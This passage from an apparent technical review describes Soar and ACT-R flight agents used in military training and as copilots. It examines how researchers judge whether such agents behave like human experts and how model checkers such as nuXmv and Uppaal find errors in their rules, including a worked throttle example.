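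The turn also points the MiG's radar away from the other aircraft. When three aircraft appear on the radar again, the agent has to work out whether they are the same three. It estimates how long it was out of contact, projects where each aircraft should be and compares these positions with the new ones. The simulator contains the right answer, but the developers withheld it so that the agent would have to solve the problem as a pilot does. They also delayed some of the agent's responses, because without a simulated body it could scan dials and turn knobs faster than any person.

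Agents talked to each other using more than 70 types of message, with wording based on what pilots say. A human or agent controller, on the ground or in the air, could tell an agent about enemy aircraft beyond its radar range or change its mission in flight. For attacks in support of ground troops, the developers were extending the agent to accept a new target and then plan the timing, weapon, altitude and direction of attack, taking into account weather, terrain and air defences.

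After landing, an agent could also answer an instructor's questions about why it acted as it did. Soar agents cannot read their own rules, so TacAir-Soar recorded its important operators in order, along with the changes in the situation, and built its explanations from these records.

### From a 48-hour exercise to a training room

TacAir-Soar's first operational exercise was Synthetic Theater of War-Europe, which linked about 2,000 real and simulated vehicles, soldiers and missiles from 19 sites in November 1994. The agents flew on all four days and shot down human pilots in simulators more than once. Surface-to-air missile batteries that the developers had not known about shot down some of the agents. Human pilots were free to fly as they liked and behaved in ways the developers had not expected.

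TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a large exercise that ran for 48 hours without a break. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that by then it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. They say the main innovations were its scale and its integration of many abilities in one system.

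RoadRunner '98 was a smaller exercise at an Air Force laboratory in Arizona. TacAir-Soar flew over 200 sorties there in five days, for the first time as friendly aircraft close to people in simulators. One trainee who had lost his leader joined up with an agent's aircraft by mistake. The agents' orders were to attack airfields and air defences. On the first two days, they shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues regard this as good for demonstrating the agents but bad for the mission, because the agents were too busy fighting to reach their targets. By the end of the week, the trainees had improved so much that the agents almost always got through to them. The simulators' graphics were also detailed enough for people to see that the agents corrected their course jerkily, which more casual observers would have missed.

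In a demonstration later that year, pilots gave spoken orders to an agent that flew as their wingman. Speech software converted the orders to text and the agent's replies to speech. A new pilot needed only about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. At one point, after imprecise orders had sent the wingman out of sight, the leader told it to turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The wingman held its course and asked for an authentication code, as the procedures required for an unknown directive, and obeyed once the leader gave the right code. A human wingman might instead have recognised the leader's voice.

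### A wingman with several goals at once

Jones, Wallace and Wessling (2004) adapted the method to helicopters in *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft*. The Army often used its expensive flight simulators one at a time, although military helicopters normally fly at least in pairs. The new agent, Helo-Soar, was meant to fly the second helicopter.

A wingman has to take part in an attack while staying with its leader, which would be awkward with TacAir-Soar's single goal stack. Helo-Soar therefore keeps its goals as a network in working memory. Rules add a goal such as attack-area or follow-leader when the situation requires it, and Soar removes the goal when those conditions no longer hold. Several goals can be active at once, and the operators that serve them alternate. The agent can act to hold formation between starting an attack and firing the first shot without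 disturbing either goal.

This flexibility makes the parts of the agent harder to separate, because one subgoal can serve several goals. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these connections limit how far engineers can isolate pieces of knowledge. An engineer who wants to verify the attack rules separately would first have to find out which other goals can affect them.

Helo-Soar runs in parallel with its simulator, whereas earlier agents ran in lockstep with theirs. If the simulator sends several updates before Soar's next input phase, the agent gets only the latest one. It can therefore miss something that appears and disappears between two input phases, even if it has a rule for responding to it. The 2004 paper describes initial work and reports no trials with pilots.

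### A teammate with a mouse and a keyboard

Slowness may be useful in an agent meant to replace a person in team training. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, argues that people who train with a perfect, instant teammate will expect the same from human colleagues. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners therefore built an agent in ACT-R that can forget things and takes about as long as a person to act. It pilots a simulated drone while two people act as navigator and photographer. In 40-minute missions, the three fly to targets and photograph them, communicating only by text.

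The agent uses the same screen as a human pilot, through ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands. Its six goals are to set the airspeed, altitude, course and waypoint, and to send and receive messages. To set a waypoint, it clicks a button to step forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 names. If the display shows BEP and the navigator wants BEO, the agent compares the names letter by letter until it finds a difference, here between P and O. It then retrieves from memory the parts of the alphabet that contain these letters, concludes that O comes first and clicks backwards. One line of code could have compared the names, but the designers wanted the agent to do it as a person would. They divided the alphabet into six groups, adapting a psychological model in which the groups follow the phrasing of the alphabet song.

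ACT-R can fire only one rule at a time, so the agent cannot adjust the aircraft while it is reading a message. The reading and flying parts therefore take turns, each handing over control when it finishes. Only the rules that update the agent's picture of the situation can fire regardless of which part has control.

Franz Inc.'s *Synthetic Teammate* describes how the designers had text messages from an experiment with all-human teams for the language part of the agent. The complete agent became one of the largest cognitive models anyone had built, and in tests, teams that included it performed as well on their missions as all-human teams. The agent's inputs could vary so unpredictably that the developers needed special tools to run many missions and analyse its behaviour to the millisecond, according to *How do you ensure the reliability of an intelligent agent?*, a note by Aptima, one of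 the companies involved.

### Learning from flights that went well

Combat tactics are written down in doctrine, but much of what keeps airline flights safe is routine improvisation that nobody records. Safety investigators mostly study accidents, which are rare in airline flying. NASA researchers instead looked at what people do when flights go well. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues started from 29 reports submitted to a NASA database about arrivals at Charlotte airport in North Carolina. The reports contained 39 narratives, in which the researchers found 99 statements about behaviour that helped to keep a flight safe. They sorted these into 19 strategies for anticipating, monitoring, responding to and learning from disruptions. One strategy is to predict whether a colleague lacks necessary information.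 Another is to keep to the current plan while collecting more information, because acting without it could make matters worse.

They then applied some of these strategies to a cargo drone that has lost its radio link. Its basic plan came from a flight manual for the MQ-9 drone, a military planning document and interviews with drone pilots. Over a populated area, the drone waits one minute for the link to return and then flies back to base. Over an unpopulated area, it descends for a minute to try to regain the link, then climbs and continues. Over a lightly populated area, two parts of the plan apply, one with a one-minute wait and the other with an eight-minute wait. If the drone is about to reach a populated area, a Soar rule starts a two-minute timer, based on the strategy of adjusting a plan to the risk.

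The overlap between the two waiting times also gave the agent a chance to learn. Neogi and colleagues report that the agent created new timers of two and four minutes and came to prefer shorter ones, which they interpret as an inclination to check the surroundings more often. But the learned rule they print only ranks a two-minute timer above a four-minute one when both are already candidates, and it has no condition about the ground below.

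The contribution of the airline strategies is also hard to judge. Neogi and colleagues used them to classify rules, some of which already existed, and to guide the agent's learning. The example doesn't test whether an engineer could derive good rules for a drone from the 19 strategies alone.

### The price of writing it all down

Writing knowledge by hand takes a lot of work, and the result covers only the situations that the engineers and their experts thought of. In 1995, TacAir-Soar was competent mainly at fighting beyond visual range, and extending it to helicopters meant adding new tactics and new ways to reason about hills and trees. Its developers found that fixed messages worked in the scenarios they had tried, but they expected to need something more flexible. After the exercises in 1998, its aircraft could still avoid missiles only by manoeuvring, and the developers were working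 to add decoys and jamming.

Researchers continue to build flight agents in Soar despite these difficulties. Soar's *Publications* lists CogMUS, a framework by Hu and colleagues (2025) for understanding missions in groups of cooperating drones, and a method by Ding and colleagues (2024) for joint decisions among several unmanned vehicles. It also lists a 2025 paper by Wray, Jones and Laird on what an agent needs in order to recognise and respond quickly to unfamiliar events it wasn't designed to handle. Other researchers are trying to reduce the effort by having language models write the rules.

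This effort gives engineers an agent whose knowledge people can examine. TacAir-Soar's developers linked rules to the doctrine and interviews behind them, so a reviewer who disagreed with a manoeuvre could trace it to its source. Reviewers could also inspect the agent's decisions while it flew. Military experts found that seeing the raw inputs to those decisions was not enough, and the developers added a display of how the agent understood the situation. Experts could then see whether a bad decision came from misreading the situation or from choosing a poor tactic.

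These tools work best for one rule or one decision at a time. A link to doctrine can justify a rule for attacking enemy fighters and another for bombing an airfield. But in RoadRunner, the agents' problem was how often the fighting kept them from bombing, which depended on the enemy and on the trainees who were supposed to protect them.

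## What it means for an agent to behave like an expert

Researchers often report that an agent flies like a pilot. For example, *Modeling pilot flight performance on take-off task with QN-ACTR* (Xu, 2022) describes a model that can fly in a way similar to human pilots in various conditions. "Similar" can mean at least four things. The agent may look human to observers. It may reach the same outcomes, such as accuracy or the number of completed missions. It may make the same decisions in the same situations. Or it may reason by the same process, reading the same instruments for the same reasons. Each claim needs its own test, and an agent can pass one test and fail another.

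### One drone, three ways to fly it

In the early 2000s, the Air Force Research Laboratory built an ACT-R model of a pilot flying a Predator drone. Ball, Gluck and colleagues, in *Comparing Three Variants of a Computational Process Model of Basic Aircraft Maneuvering*, tested it on seven manoeuvres in a simulator, with only instruments to go by. In the first, the pilot has to slow from 67 to 62 knots at a constant rate over 60 seconds while holding altitude and heading. In the last, airspeed, altitude and heading all have to change at once. The score measures how far each of the three strays from its ideal value:

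deviation = √(average of (actual value − ideal value)²)

The researchers converted the three deviations to a common scale and added them.

Pilots have two kinds of instrument for this task. Control instruments show pitch, bank and engine speed, and respond to the controls at once. Performance instruments show airspeed, altitude and heading, which respond after a delay. Novices tend to chase the delayed readings and overcorrect, so the aircraft swings back and forth. An expert knows in advance that a pitch of 3 degrees and an engine speed of 4,300 rpm will hold the Predator level at 67 knots.

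One variant of the model lacked this knowledge of settings, and on many trials it came close to losing control of the aircraft. A "crosscheck" variant knew the settings and looked over all the instruments in turn. A "control-focus" variant also knew them, but when a control instrument's reading was far off, this variant kept watching that instrument and adjusting until the reading was right. Each variant flew every manoeuvre 20 times.

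The control-focus variant flew about as well as seven experienced pilots. Its performance was within the 95% confidence interval for their average on five manoeuvres, better on one and worse on one. The crosscheck variant flew worse than the pilots overall. The control-focus variant was therefore the better imitation, judged by outcomes.

However, eye-movement recordings from two other experts on the first three manoeuvres showed that they looked at the control instruments less than the control-focus variant did. The crosscheck variant came closer to them. One of the two almost never looked at the engine speed. Ball and colleagues suggest that this pilot may have judged the throttle by the position of the arm, a sense that ACT-R does not simulate. Two experts are a small sample, especially when they differ this much, but the example shows how an agent can match pilots' results without attending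 to the same things.

### Looking human to observers

The natural test of whether an agent looks human is a version of the Turing test, in which observers watch flights by people and by the agent and say which is which. Observers who cannot tell will be right about half the time. However, a small test can easily miss a visible difference. Someone who is only guessing gets 14 or more out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so even 14 correct answers would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for concluding that observers can tell the difference.

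The result also depends on who is watching, as TacAir-Soar's jerky course corrections showed in RoadRunner. Observers' expectations matter too. In one experiment in Cooke, Demir and McNeese's *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016), every team had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams liked the pilot more, gave the pilot more suggestions and, in later missions, felt less workload.

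Looking human is in any case a weak recommendation for a pilot, since bad pilots look human as well.

### Reaching the same outcomes

Researchers compare outcomes by scoring people and agents on the same task. The Air Force's AMBR project (Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation) did this with several architectures. Moderators at BBN Technologies chose a task and collected data from people, and separate teams built models to match the data. The first task was a simplified form of air traffic control in which the controller had to handle several jobs at once. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models, built in ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar, approximated the trends and averages in the human data. But the models handled multitasking in different ways, so they could not all be right about how people do it, and matching the averages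 was not enough to show which, if any, was right.

Agents also match human experts more easily when there is less to decide. Callantine (2006) compared an air traffic control agent, running four different strategies, with human controllers. The agent came closer to the humans when there were fewer instructions to choose from and the aircraft's behavior was more constrained. A good match on a narrow task therefore does not reliably predict how an agent will compare on a more open one.

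The synthetic teammate, the ACT-R agent that pilots a simulated drone with a human navigator and photographer, had a harder test. Cooke and colleagues compared 30 teams over five missions each. The pilot was the agent in ten teams, a newcomer to the task in another ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Team and pilot scores both start at 1,000 and drop for problems such as alarms and straying off course.

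| Average | Agent as pilot | Newcomer as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The claim that teams with the agent did as well as all-human teams is based on the difference between 293 and 249 not being statistically significant. But the humans in that comparison were students who had just learned the task. Teams with an experienced pilot did significantly better than both of these groups of teams.

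As a pilot, the agent did significantly worse than the newcomers. Its scores varied about three times as much as theirs. Between the first mission and the fourth, its scores fell while the newcomers' rose. Myers suggests that teams with the agent changed how they worked to compensate for some of its weaknesses, which may be partly why the team scores held up. An agent can therefore reach the same team outcome as a person while its colleagues do more of the work.

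### Making the same decisions

Comparing an expert's decisions with an agent's requires a record of what both did at each point and which goals they were pursuing. A program can log the agent's goals, but the expert has to state theirs, either during the task or just afterwards.

The simplest comparison lines up two records and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. This works badly for experts, who can do the same job in many acceptable orders. Any order that nobody has recorded looks like an error, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the task.

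Wallace and Laird (2003), in *Behavior Bounding*, proposed comparing summaries of the records instead. Wallace (2009), in a longer paper with the same title, explains how a program builds these summaries. Suppose a pilot flying to a waypoint sets the altitude to 30,000 feet, computes a heading and then sets the heading. The program draws a tree with the goal "achieve waypoint" at the top and the three actions below it. It marks all three as necessary, in that order and at that altitude. On a second flight, the pilot computes the heading before setting the altitude, this time to 20,000 feet. The program drops the rule about the order of these two steps and widens the altitude to a range from 20,000 to 30,000 feet. If the pilot sets only the heading on a third flight, the program no longer requires all three actions.

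The program builds a second tree from the agent's runs and compares the two:

- If the agent's tree allows nothing that the expert's tree rules out, the agent is probably behaving correctly.
- If the goals break down in the same way but the agent uses orders or values that the expert's tree excludes, its behaviour is suspect.
- If the goals break down differently, the agent is wrong.

The breakdown of goals alone is a strong test. If a tree splits each goal in two and ends in 16 actions, only about one in 640 million orderings of those actions fits it.

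To measure how well behavior bounding finds errors, Wallace needed to know every error. He therefore used a correct Soar agent as the expert instead of a person, and made faulty copies by changing its knowledge at random. On a simple object-finding task, behavior bounding did at least as well as comparing sequences in six of seven groups of tests. In a more realistic combat simulation built on a commercial video game, it missed every error in two of six groups. In the other four, only about one in five of the differences it reported was a real error.

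Many of the false alarms came from operators, such as TacAir-Soar's interpret-maneuver, that did not serve the goal above them. When Wallace left such operators out, about one in three reported differences was real, but leaving them out could miss errors in those operators.

Wallace then asked five Soar programmers to debug two faulty agents each, one with the program's report and one without. Each agent differed from the correct one by a single rule. Both still found the object every time, so testing only outcomes would not have revealed the errors. One could carry out the task in 12 ways, only four of which matched the expert. The programmers identified the errors significantly faster with the report, but took about as long to fix them as they did without it. Wallace had picked errors that he expected the method to reveal, but he thought it might help even more with complex agents, whose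 records take longer to read.

The tree's simplicity also hides some errors. If a pilot checks the fuel, calls the tower and checks the fuel again, the tree has only one place for "check fuel", so the program allows the check before or after the call. It then accepts an agent that checks the fuel only after calling the tower, which the pilot never did. Such overgeneralisation caused the method's one clear defeat on the object-finding task.

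### Reasoning by the same process

Researchers can't record a pilot's reasoning directly, so they look for evidence of it, such as eye movements or what pilots say. For *Verbal Protocol Analysis for Validation of UAV Operator Model*, Purtee, Krusmark and colleagues (2003) asked seven pilots to think aloud on every other trial of the Predator manoeuvres. The pilots averaged 3,818 hours in operational aircraft, but none had flown a Predator. The researchers divided the recordings into 15,548 short statements and sorted them by subject. They also asked the pilots after each manoeuvre what strategy they had used.

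The model's scores already followed those of the pilots fairly well. Across the seven manoeuvres, *r*² was 0.64, so the manoeuvres the pilots found hard tended to be hard for the model too. But *r*² ignores a constant gap, so a model that flew every manoeuvre worse by the same amount could still reach a perfect 1. On a measure that counts such gaps, the model was an average of 3.45 standard errors away from the pilots. The researchers report that a single pilot differs from the other six by a comparable amount.

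The pilots' words were harder to interpret. Purtee and colleagues expected pilots who relied on control settings, as the model does, to mention control instruments at least as often as performance instruments. Instead, the pilots mentioned performance instruments four to five times as often as control instruments. Yet when asked afterwards, all seven described a strategy based on control settings for every manoeuvre.

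The researchers sided with the later accounts, arguing that the pitch display is an unlabelled picture and so is harder to put into words during a demanding task than a number such as airspeed. That is plausible, but the strategy comes from the Air Force's manual on instrument flight, and five of the seven pilots were instructors. In the later accounts, they may have described how one ought to fly rather than what they had just done.

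Other comparisons gave clearer answers. The pilots talked about heading mostly in manoeuvres that involved a turn, and the model shifts its attention similarly. However, the pilots seemed slightly more likely to look at the clock near the recommended checkpoints, presumably because they could feel time passing, a sense the model lacks.

### From likeness to safety

Imitating experts is appealing in aviation partly because of a safety argument: experts perform the task safely, the agent behaves like an expert, so the agent is safe. This follows only if "behaves like" covers everything experts do that keeps a flight safe, in every situation the agent will face.

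The argument works best if the agent makes the same decisions as experts in all relevant situations, because its decisions would then be as safe as theirs. Looking human does not meet the argument's condition, and neither does matching experts' scores, since an agent can earn the same scores in different ways and with different rare failures. Nobody can observe every relevant situation, so a defender of the argument might point to how the agent reasons. An agent that reasons from the same knowledge in the same way as a pilot should also act like one in situations that nobody has tested. This is the best reason to care about the reasoning process, but the Predator study shows how hard it is to establish that the agent's process matches the expert's.

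Evidence that an agent behaves like an expert comes from a sample of situations, and the choice of sample can change the result. Before its trials with people, the synthetic teammate averaged 889 points over 120 test runs with simple software partners, more than the newcomers scored in the later experiment. It scored 608 with human partners, even though the researchers had given them message templates and warned them, for example, that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint "H-area".

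More data helps, but only within limits. Wallace gives a formula for how many recorded runs are enough to learn an expert's tree:

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × ((*N*² + *N*) ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))

Here *N* is the number of goals and actions in the tree, *ε* is the tolerated error rate, and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For the combat simulation's tree of 44 goals and actions, with both *ε* and *δ* at 5%, the formula gives about 27,500 runs. This is a worst case, and the true number may be much smaller because the tree restricts the order only of steps that belong to the same goal. The guarantee assumes that future situations come from the same mix as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover an emergency that is missing from that mix.

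The method also needs less data because it assumes that goals are independent. If a task has two goals and four ways to achieve each, there are 16 combinations, but four well-chosen runs are enough for the program to accept all 16. An expert might avoid one of those combinations because it is dangerous, and the tree would not show that the expert avoids it.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out by testing. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Each variant of the Predator model flew 140 flights, which could at best rule out failure rates above roughly 2%, and a 2% failure rate is far too high for an aircraft carrying passengers.

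Researchers may also remove failures from the data for good reasons. The Predator studies compared the model only with the pilots' successful trials, because the aim was to model skilled flying and the pilots were still learning the simulator. This left out what experts do when a manoeuvre goes wrong. In the teammate experiment, the agent stopped interacting with its human partners in four of its 50 missions. Cooke and colleagues treated these as missing data and filled in estimated scores. That makes sense for comparing how well the teams usually coordinate, but those four missions would matter most in a safety assessment.

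The experiment also included surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. Teams with the experimenter as pilot dealt with significantly more of them than the other teams. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, an analysis of the responses, describes the teams with the agent as rigid because they reorganised less. People would most want an agent to act like an expert when something unexpected happens, but records of experts are least useful then.

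Experts also differ from one another, so it is not obvious which one an agent should resemble. Two of the Predator pilots reported using trim, which relieves the pressure needed on the controls, while a third tried it and gave up and the others did not report using it. An average of several experts may match none of them: if half of a group of pilots pass a storm on the left and half on the right, the average course goes through the storm. Behavior bounding avoids this by accepting whatever any of the recorded experts did, but it can then approve a mixture, such as one pilot's speed with another's altitude, that none of them would have flown. The comparison with the Predator pilots more sensibly tests whether the agent differs from the experts more than they differ from each other, though this test becomes easier to pass the more the experts disagree.

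Experts also make mistakes. Byrne and Kirlik, in *Using Computational Cognitive Modeling to Diagnose Possible Sources of Aviation Error*, modelled pilots taxiing at an airport in ACT-R to find possible sources of error. They identified five decision strategies, from slow, precise ones to quick rules of thumb. An agent that copied the pilots faithfully would make the same mistakes. A single lapse by an expert can also distort the standard that agents are compared against. If an expert forgets to call the tower on one recorded flight, behavior bounding stops treating the call as necessary, and an agent that never calls the tower may pass.

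Experts also may not perform the task safely on their own. Airline pilots work with a colleague who watches for their errors, and with controllers who may notice what both have missed. Their safety record depends on all of these people, so an agent that matched one pilot exactly would not necessarily have the same record. Licensing examiners also judge human pilots on a small sample of flying, but they can assume many abilities that people share, such as noticing that a colleague has stopped answering.

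Expert likeness is still useful evidence. Comparing an agent with experts can expose errors that no requirement covers, and pilots can more easily anticipate an agent that works in familiar ways. Likeness supports a claim of safety in situations similar to those tested, but it is much weaker evidence of safety in other situations.

### Which human limits to copy

The Predator model is meant to show how pilots perform, and its developers said that they were not creating an autopilot. The model is therefore deliberately restricted. It looks at one instrument at a time, although software could read them all at once, and each cycle of looking, judging and adjusting takes between half a second and a second. Its rules use only a few remembered values at any moment.

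They can also suit the roles of opponent and teammate in training, where they should be no faster than the people they stand in for. But Myers reports that the synthetic teammate took more than a decade and millions of dollars to develop. Myers estimates that even if it cut the cost of training a three-person team by a third, recovering the investment would probably take another decade. Myers leaves open whether every use needs such a detailed imitation, and which parts could be simpler.

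A copilot has a different job, because it should notice what the pilot misses. Suppose a pilot overlooks one warning in 100. If the copilot also overlooks one in 100, but independently, both will miss the same warning only once in 10,000. If the copilot overlooks exactly the same warnings as the pilot, the pair will still miss one in 100. The more closely a copilot reproduces the pilot's lapses, the less it adds to safety, so its designers have good reason to leave out forgetting, slow reading and the habit of looking at one instrument at a time.

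Some expert habits are worth copying, especially those that help other people. In the teammate experiment, only the teams whose pilot asked for and shared information at the right time improved over the missions. A copilot agent should copy that habit and pace its messages so that a person can follow them, but it doesn't need to take as long to read an altimeter as a human pilot does.

Once designers choose which of an expert's traits to keep, overall resemblance to the expert is no longer the right measure of success. They need separate requirements, such as "contact the tower before landing", that they can prove or test. Experts often cannot list such requirements, but Wallace suggests that designers could derive them, in temporal logic, from the trees built from the experts' behaviour. For example, an engineer could discard any recorded flight on which the pilot forgot to call the tower,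 derive the rule from the rest, and require the agent to call every time.

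## Checking an agent's rules with a model checker

A model checker needs a model of the agent to check a requirement such as "contact the tower before landing", but nuXmv cannot read Soar rules. A person or a program has to rewrite the rules as a transition system, which consists of a set of variables, their starting values and how each can change from one step to the next. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that translates the air-taxi copilot's rules into this form.

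### From rules to a transition system

The translator first lists every attribute in the rules and expands Soar's shorthand. The takeoff rule, for example, finds the throttle reading by following a path from the state to the flight data, and this path becomes a single variable in nuXmv. Each variable needs a type, which Soar does not require, so the translator has to infer from the rules whether the variable holds whole numbers, real numbers or words from a list, such as "vertical" and "horizontal".

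The translator turns a rule's conditions into a guard, an expression that must be true before a change can happen. It turns the rule's actions into updates, which give variables their next values. Finally, it replaces Soar's five phases with a controller that alternates between two states, start and run. In the start state, the model checks for a rule whose conditions hold, and in the run state it applies the updates.

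The small model below follows the same plan. Besides the takeoff rule, it has two rules invented for the example. One proposes an operator named hold when the throttle is above 0.9, and the other raises the throttle by 0.2 whenever the takeoff operator is selected. The model stores the throttle in tenths, so 9 stands for 0.9.

```
MODULE main
VAR
  phase       : {start, run};
  name        : {takeoff, landing};
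  flight_mode : {vertical, horizontal};
  operator    : {none, takeoff, hold};
  throttle    : integer;
INIT throttle >= 0 & throttle <= 8
ASSIGN
  name := takeoff;
  flight_mode := vertical;
  init(phase) := start;
  next(phase) := case
    phase = start : run;
    TRUE : start;
  esac;
  init(operator) := none;
  next(operator) := case
    phase = start & name = takeoff
      & flight_mode = vertical & throttle < 9 : takeoff;
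    phase = start & throttle > 9 : hold;
    TRUE : operator;
  esac;
  next(throttle) := case
    phase = run & operator = takeoff : throttle + 2;
    TRUE : throttle;
  esac;
INVARSPEC throttle <= 10
LTLSPEC G (operator = takeoff -> F throttle >= 9)
```

In each "case" block, nuXmv uses the first entry whose guard holds. The entry marked TRUE applies if no other does, and here it usually leaves the variable unchanged. The throttle can start at any integer from 0 to 8, and nuXmv checks all nine possibilities.

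The last two lines are the properties. The first is an invariant, which must hold in every state the model can reach. It requires that the throttle never exceed 1.0. The second is a response property, which requires that whenever takeoff is the operator, the throttle later reaches at least 0.9.

The invariant fails, and the shortest counterexample has five states:

| Phase | Operator | Throttle | What happens next |
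|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 7 | The takeoff rule matches |
| run | takeoff | 7 | The throttle goes up by 2 |
| start | takeoff | 9 | Neither proposal rule matches, so takeoff stays |
| run | takeoff | 9 | The throttle goes up by 2 |
| start | takeoff | 11 | The throttle is above its limit |

A tester who always started at 0.6 would never see this, because the throttle would go to 0.8 and then 1.0, where the hold rule takes over. A run fails exactly when the starting value is odd. Changing "throttle > 9" to "throttle >= 9" fixes the error. The checker can then prove the invariant for all runs, because only takeoff raises the throttle, and the model adds 2 only when the throttle is at 8 or below, so it can't exceed 10.

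The response property holds with or without the correction. To violate it, a run would have to select takeoff and then keep the throttle below 9 forever, but each application adds 2. The proof therefore depends on the line that makes the throttle change with every command. If the reading could also stay the same after a command, the checker would return a loop in which the agent repeatedly commands more throttle but the reading never increases.

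### The copilot and its two scenarios

The real copilot flies in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. A Java program reads data from the simulator, compares the three position sensors, works out routes over less populated areas and passes the results to the Soar agent. A separate window shows the sensor readings, lets a person answer the agent and lets a tester add an error to the GPS position. The agent's rules cover initialization, error detection, unreliable sensors, landing, aborted landing, final touchdown and idling.

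Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the agent in two scenarios. In the first, the GPS position drifts among tall buildings, and the agent notices before the pilot. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the pilot notices first. The pilot calls for an aborted landing, which brings up a checklist for rerouting. The agent reminds the pilot that the GPS is unreliable, gives the correct position, calculates routes to other landing places and presents the best one, with reasons for the choice. The pilot can accept it or ask for alternatives.

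After translating the agent, the team ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. Some asked whether the agent would get through a normal flight, for example whether the altitude would eventually exceed 10,000. Others were invariants, such as a throttle of at most 1.0. A typical response property was

G (operator = gps-sensor-error-over-limit → F sensor-unreliable = yes)

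which means that whenever the agent selects the operator for an excessive GPS error, it later marks the sensor as unreliable. The queries on the sensor scenario took between 6 and 67 steps of execution. Those on the aborted landing took between 44 and 140, presumably because a landing comes late in a flight.

### Errors in the rules and in the translation

The team went back and forth between simulation and formal checks and listed nine findings, three of which concern the requirements that tie the agent to its pilot. Of the other six, four were errors in the agent's design:

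- The agent had no rule for the pilot's answer about an unreliable sensor, because the Java program was handling it.
- One throttle rule covered values below 0.9 and another covered values above it, which left the gap that the small model reproduces.
- After an aborted landing, the agent did not respond to the pilot's selection.
- The agent never set its abort-landing flag back to "no" after dealing with the abort.

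The missing response to the pilot would have been hard to find by flying the simulator, because the Java program and the agent together could behave correctly. But a proof about the Soar rules cannot rely on what another program does.

The remaining two findings were errors in the translation. The translator had created an unneeded variable for Soar's superstate, the link from a subgoal to the state above it. It had also declared some variables as integers although the rules used them as real numbers. The team noticed this second error because nuXmv proved some properties immediately. Among their lessons learned, they report that when a declaration was wrong, for instance that of the air brake, every property that should have failed passed.

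They do not explain how a wrong type can do this, but the tutorial for NuSMV, the checker that nuXmv extends, describes one likely mechanism. A contradiction in the model can leave a state with no successor, and some properties then become trivially true. For example, if an update requires an integer variable to become 0.5, no next state satisfies it. A temporal property must hold on all infinite runs. If every run gets stuck, there are no infinite runs to violate the property, so it is true regardless of its content.

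Such contradictions can be hard to see. *Debugging models* (2020), a set of course slides on nuXmv, gives an example with only two constraints: if *x* is 2, the next *x* must be 0, and if *y* is a, the next *x* must be 1. Each is harmless alone, but when *x* is 2 and *y* is a, the model cannot continue. nuXmv has a command that searches for such states. NuSMV's *Check for Transition Relation Totality* recommends this kind of check for models that state their transitions as general constraints, which is the form the copilot's translator produces. Another safeguard is to have the checker try to prove something false, such as "the throttle never changes", since a successful proof would show that the model is broken.

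### An earlier copilot with a runaway counter

The group had worked on verifying Soar agents for several years by then. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, describes an agent that works through pilots' checklists and lists what made it hard to translate for Uppaal, a model checker that analyses timed automata. Soar determines only at run time which object a variable refers to, its working memory is full of pointers between objects, and Uppaal had no operator for the previous value of a variable.

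By 2018 the group had automated the translation from Soar to Uppaal. Each rule became an automaton with a start state and a run state. A scheduler signalled the automata to fire, then tested whether the agent had reached its goal. If it had not, the scheduler signalled them again.

The test case was a 15-rule copilot agent for airliner takeoffs. It made the callouts a human first officer would make, such as "airspeed alive" at 80 knots, and called for the crew to abandon the takeoff if an engine failed early enough. Between events the agent had nothing to do, which in Soar leads to an impasse. The developers therefore gave it a counter, so that something would change in every cycle. The counter had no upper limit. In the simulator, some event always occurred before the counter grew too large, but Uppaal also explored runs in which nothing happened for a long time. While checking the 80-knot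 callout, Uppaal reported that the counter had gone out of range.

### ACT-R models and the size of the search

Psychologists test a theory by comparing an ACT-R model's predictions with human data, so a programming error in the model can lead them to reject a good theory or accept a bad one. In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) therefore look for three kinds of defect. A model may get stuck before it finishes the task. It may produce memories that the theory rules out, or fail to produce those the theory predicts. Or it may be unable to finish the task in the time that people need.

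The ACT-R models were translated by hand into timed automata, with one automaton for each rule and one for each fact in memory. When a rule requests a fact, any automaton with a matching fact can supply it, and the model checker Uppaal explores each possibility. It does the same when several rules match. The translation can therefore leave out utilities and activations, the numbers ACT-R normally uses to make these choices. However, it assumes a perfect memory, so a model that gets stuck only when it forgets something would pass the check.

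To see how well the method scales, Langenfeld and colleagues used models that add two numbers by counting. For each addition, Uppaal checked that every run ended with the right answer. The checks ran on a laptop.

| What increases | Size | Time | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in memory, for the same addition | 25 | 0.09 s | 165 |
| | 1,000 | 2.7 s | 165 |
| Facts in memory and counting steps | 25 | 0.1 s | 681 |
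| | 1,000 | 254.8 s | 29,931 |
| Rules, with one rule for each counting fact | 100 | 0.8 s | 11,806 |
| | 1,000 | 11.9 s | 17,230 |

They also checked a spatial-reasoning model with about 40 rules from the research literature. Uppaal showed in 146 milliseconds that the model never gets stuck for any combination of two premises and a conclusion.

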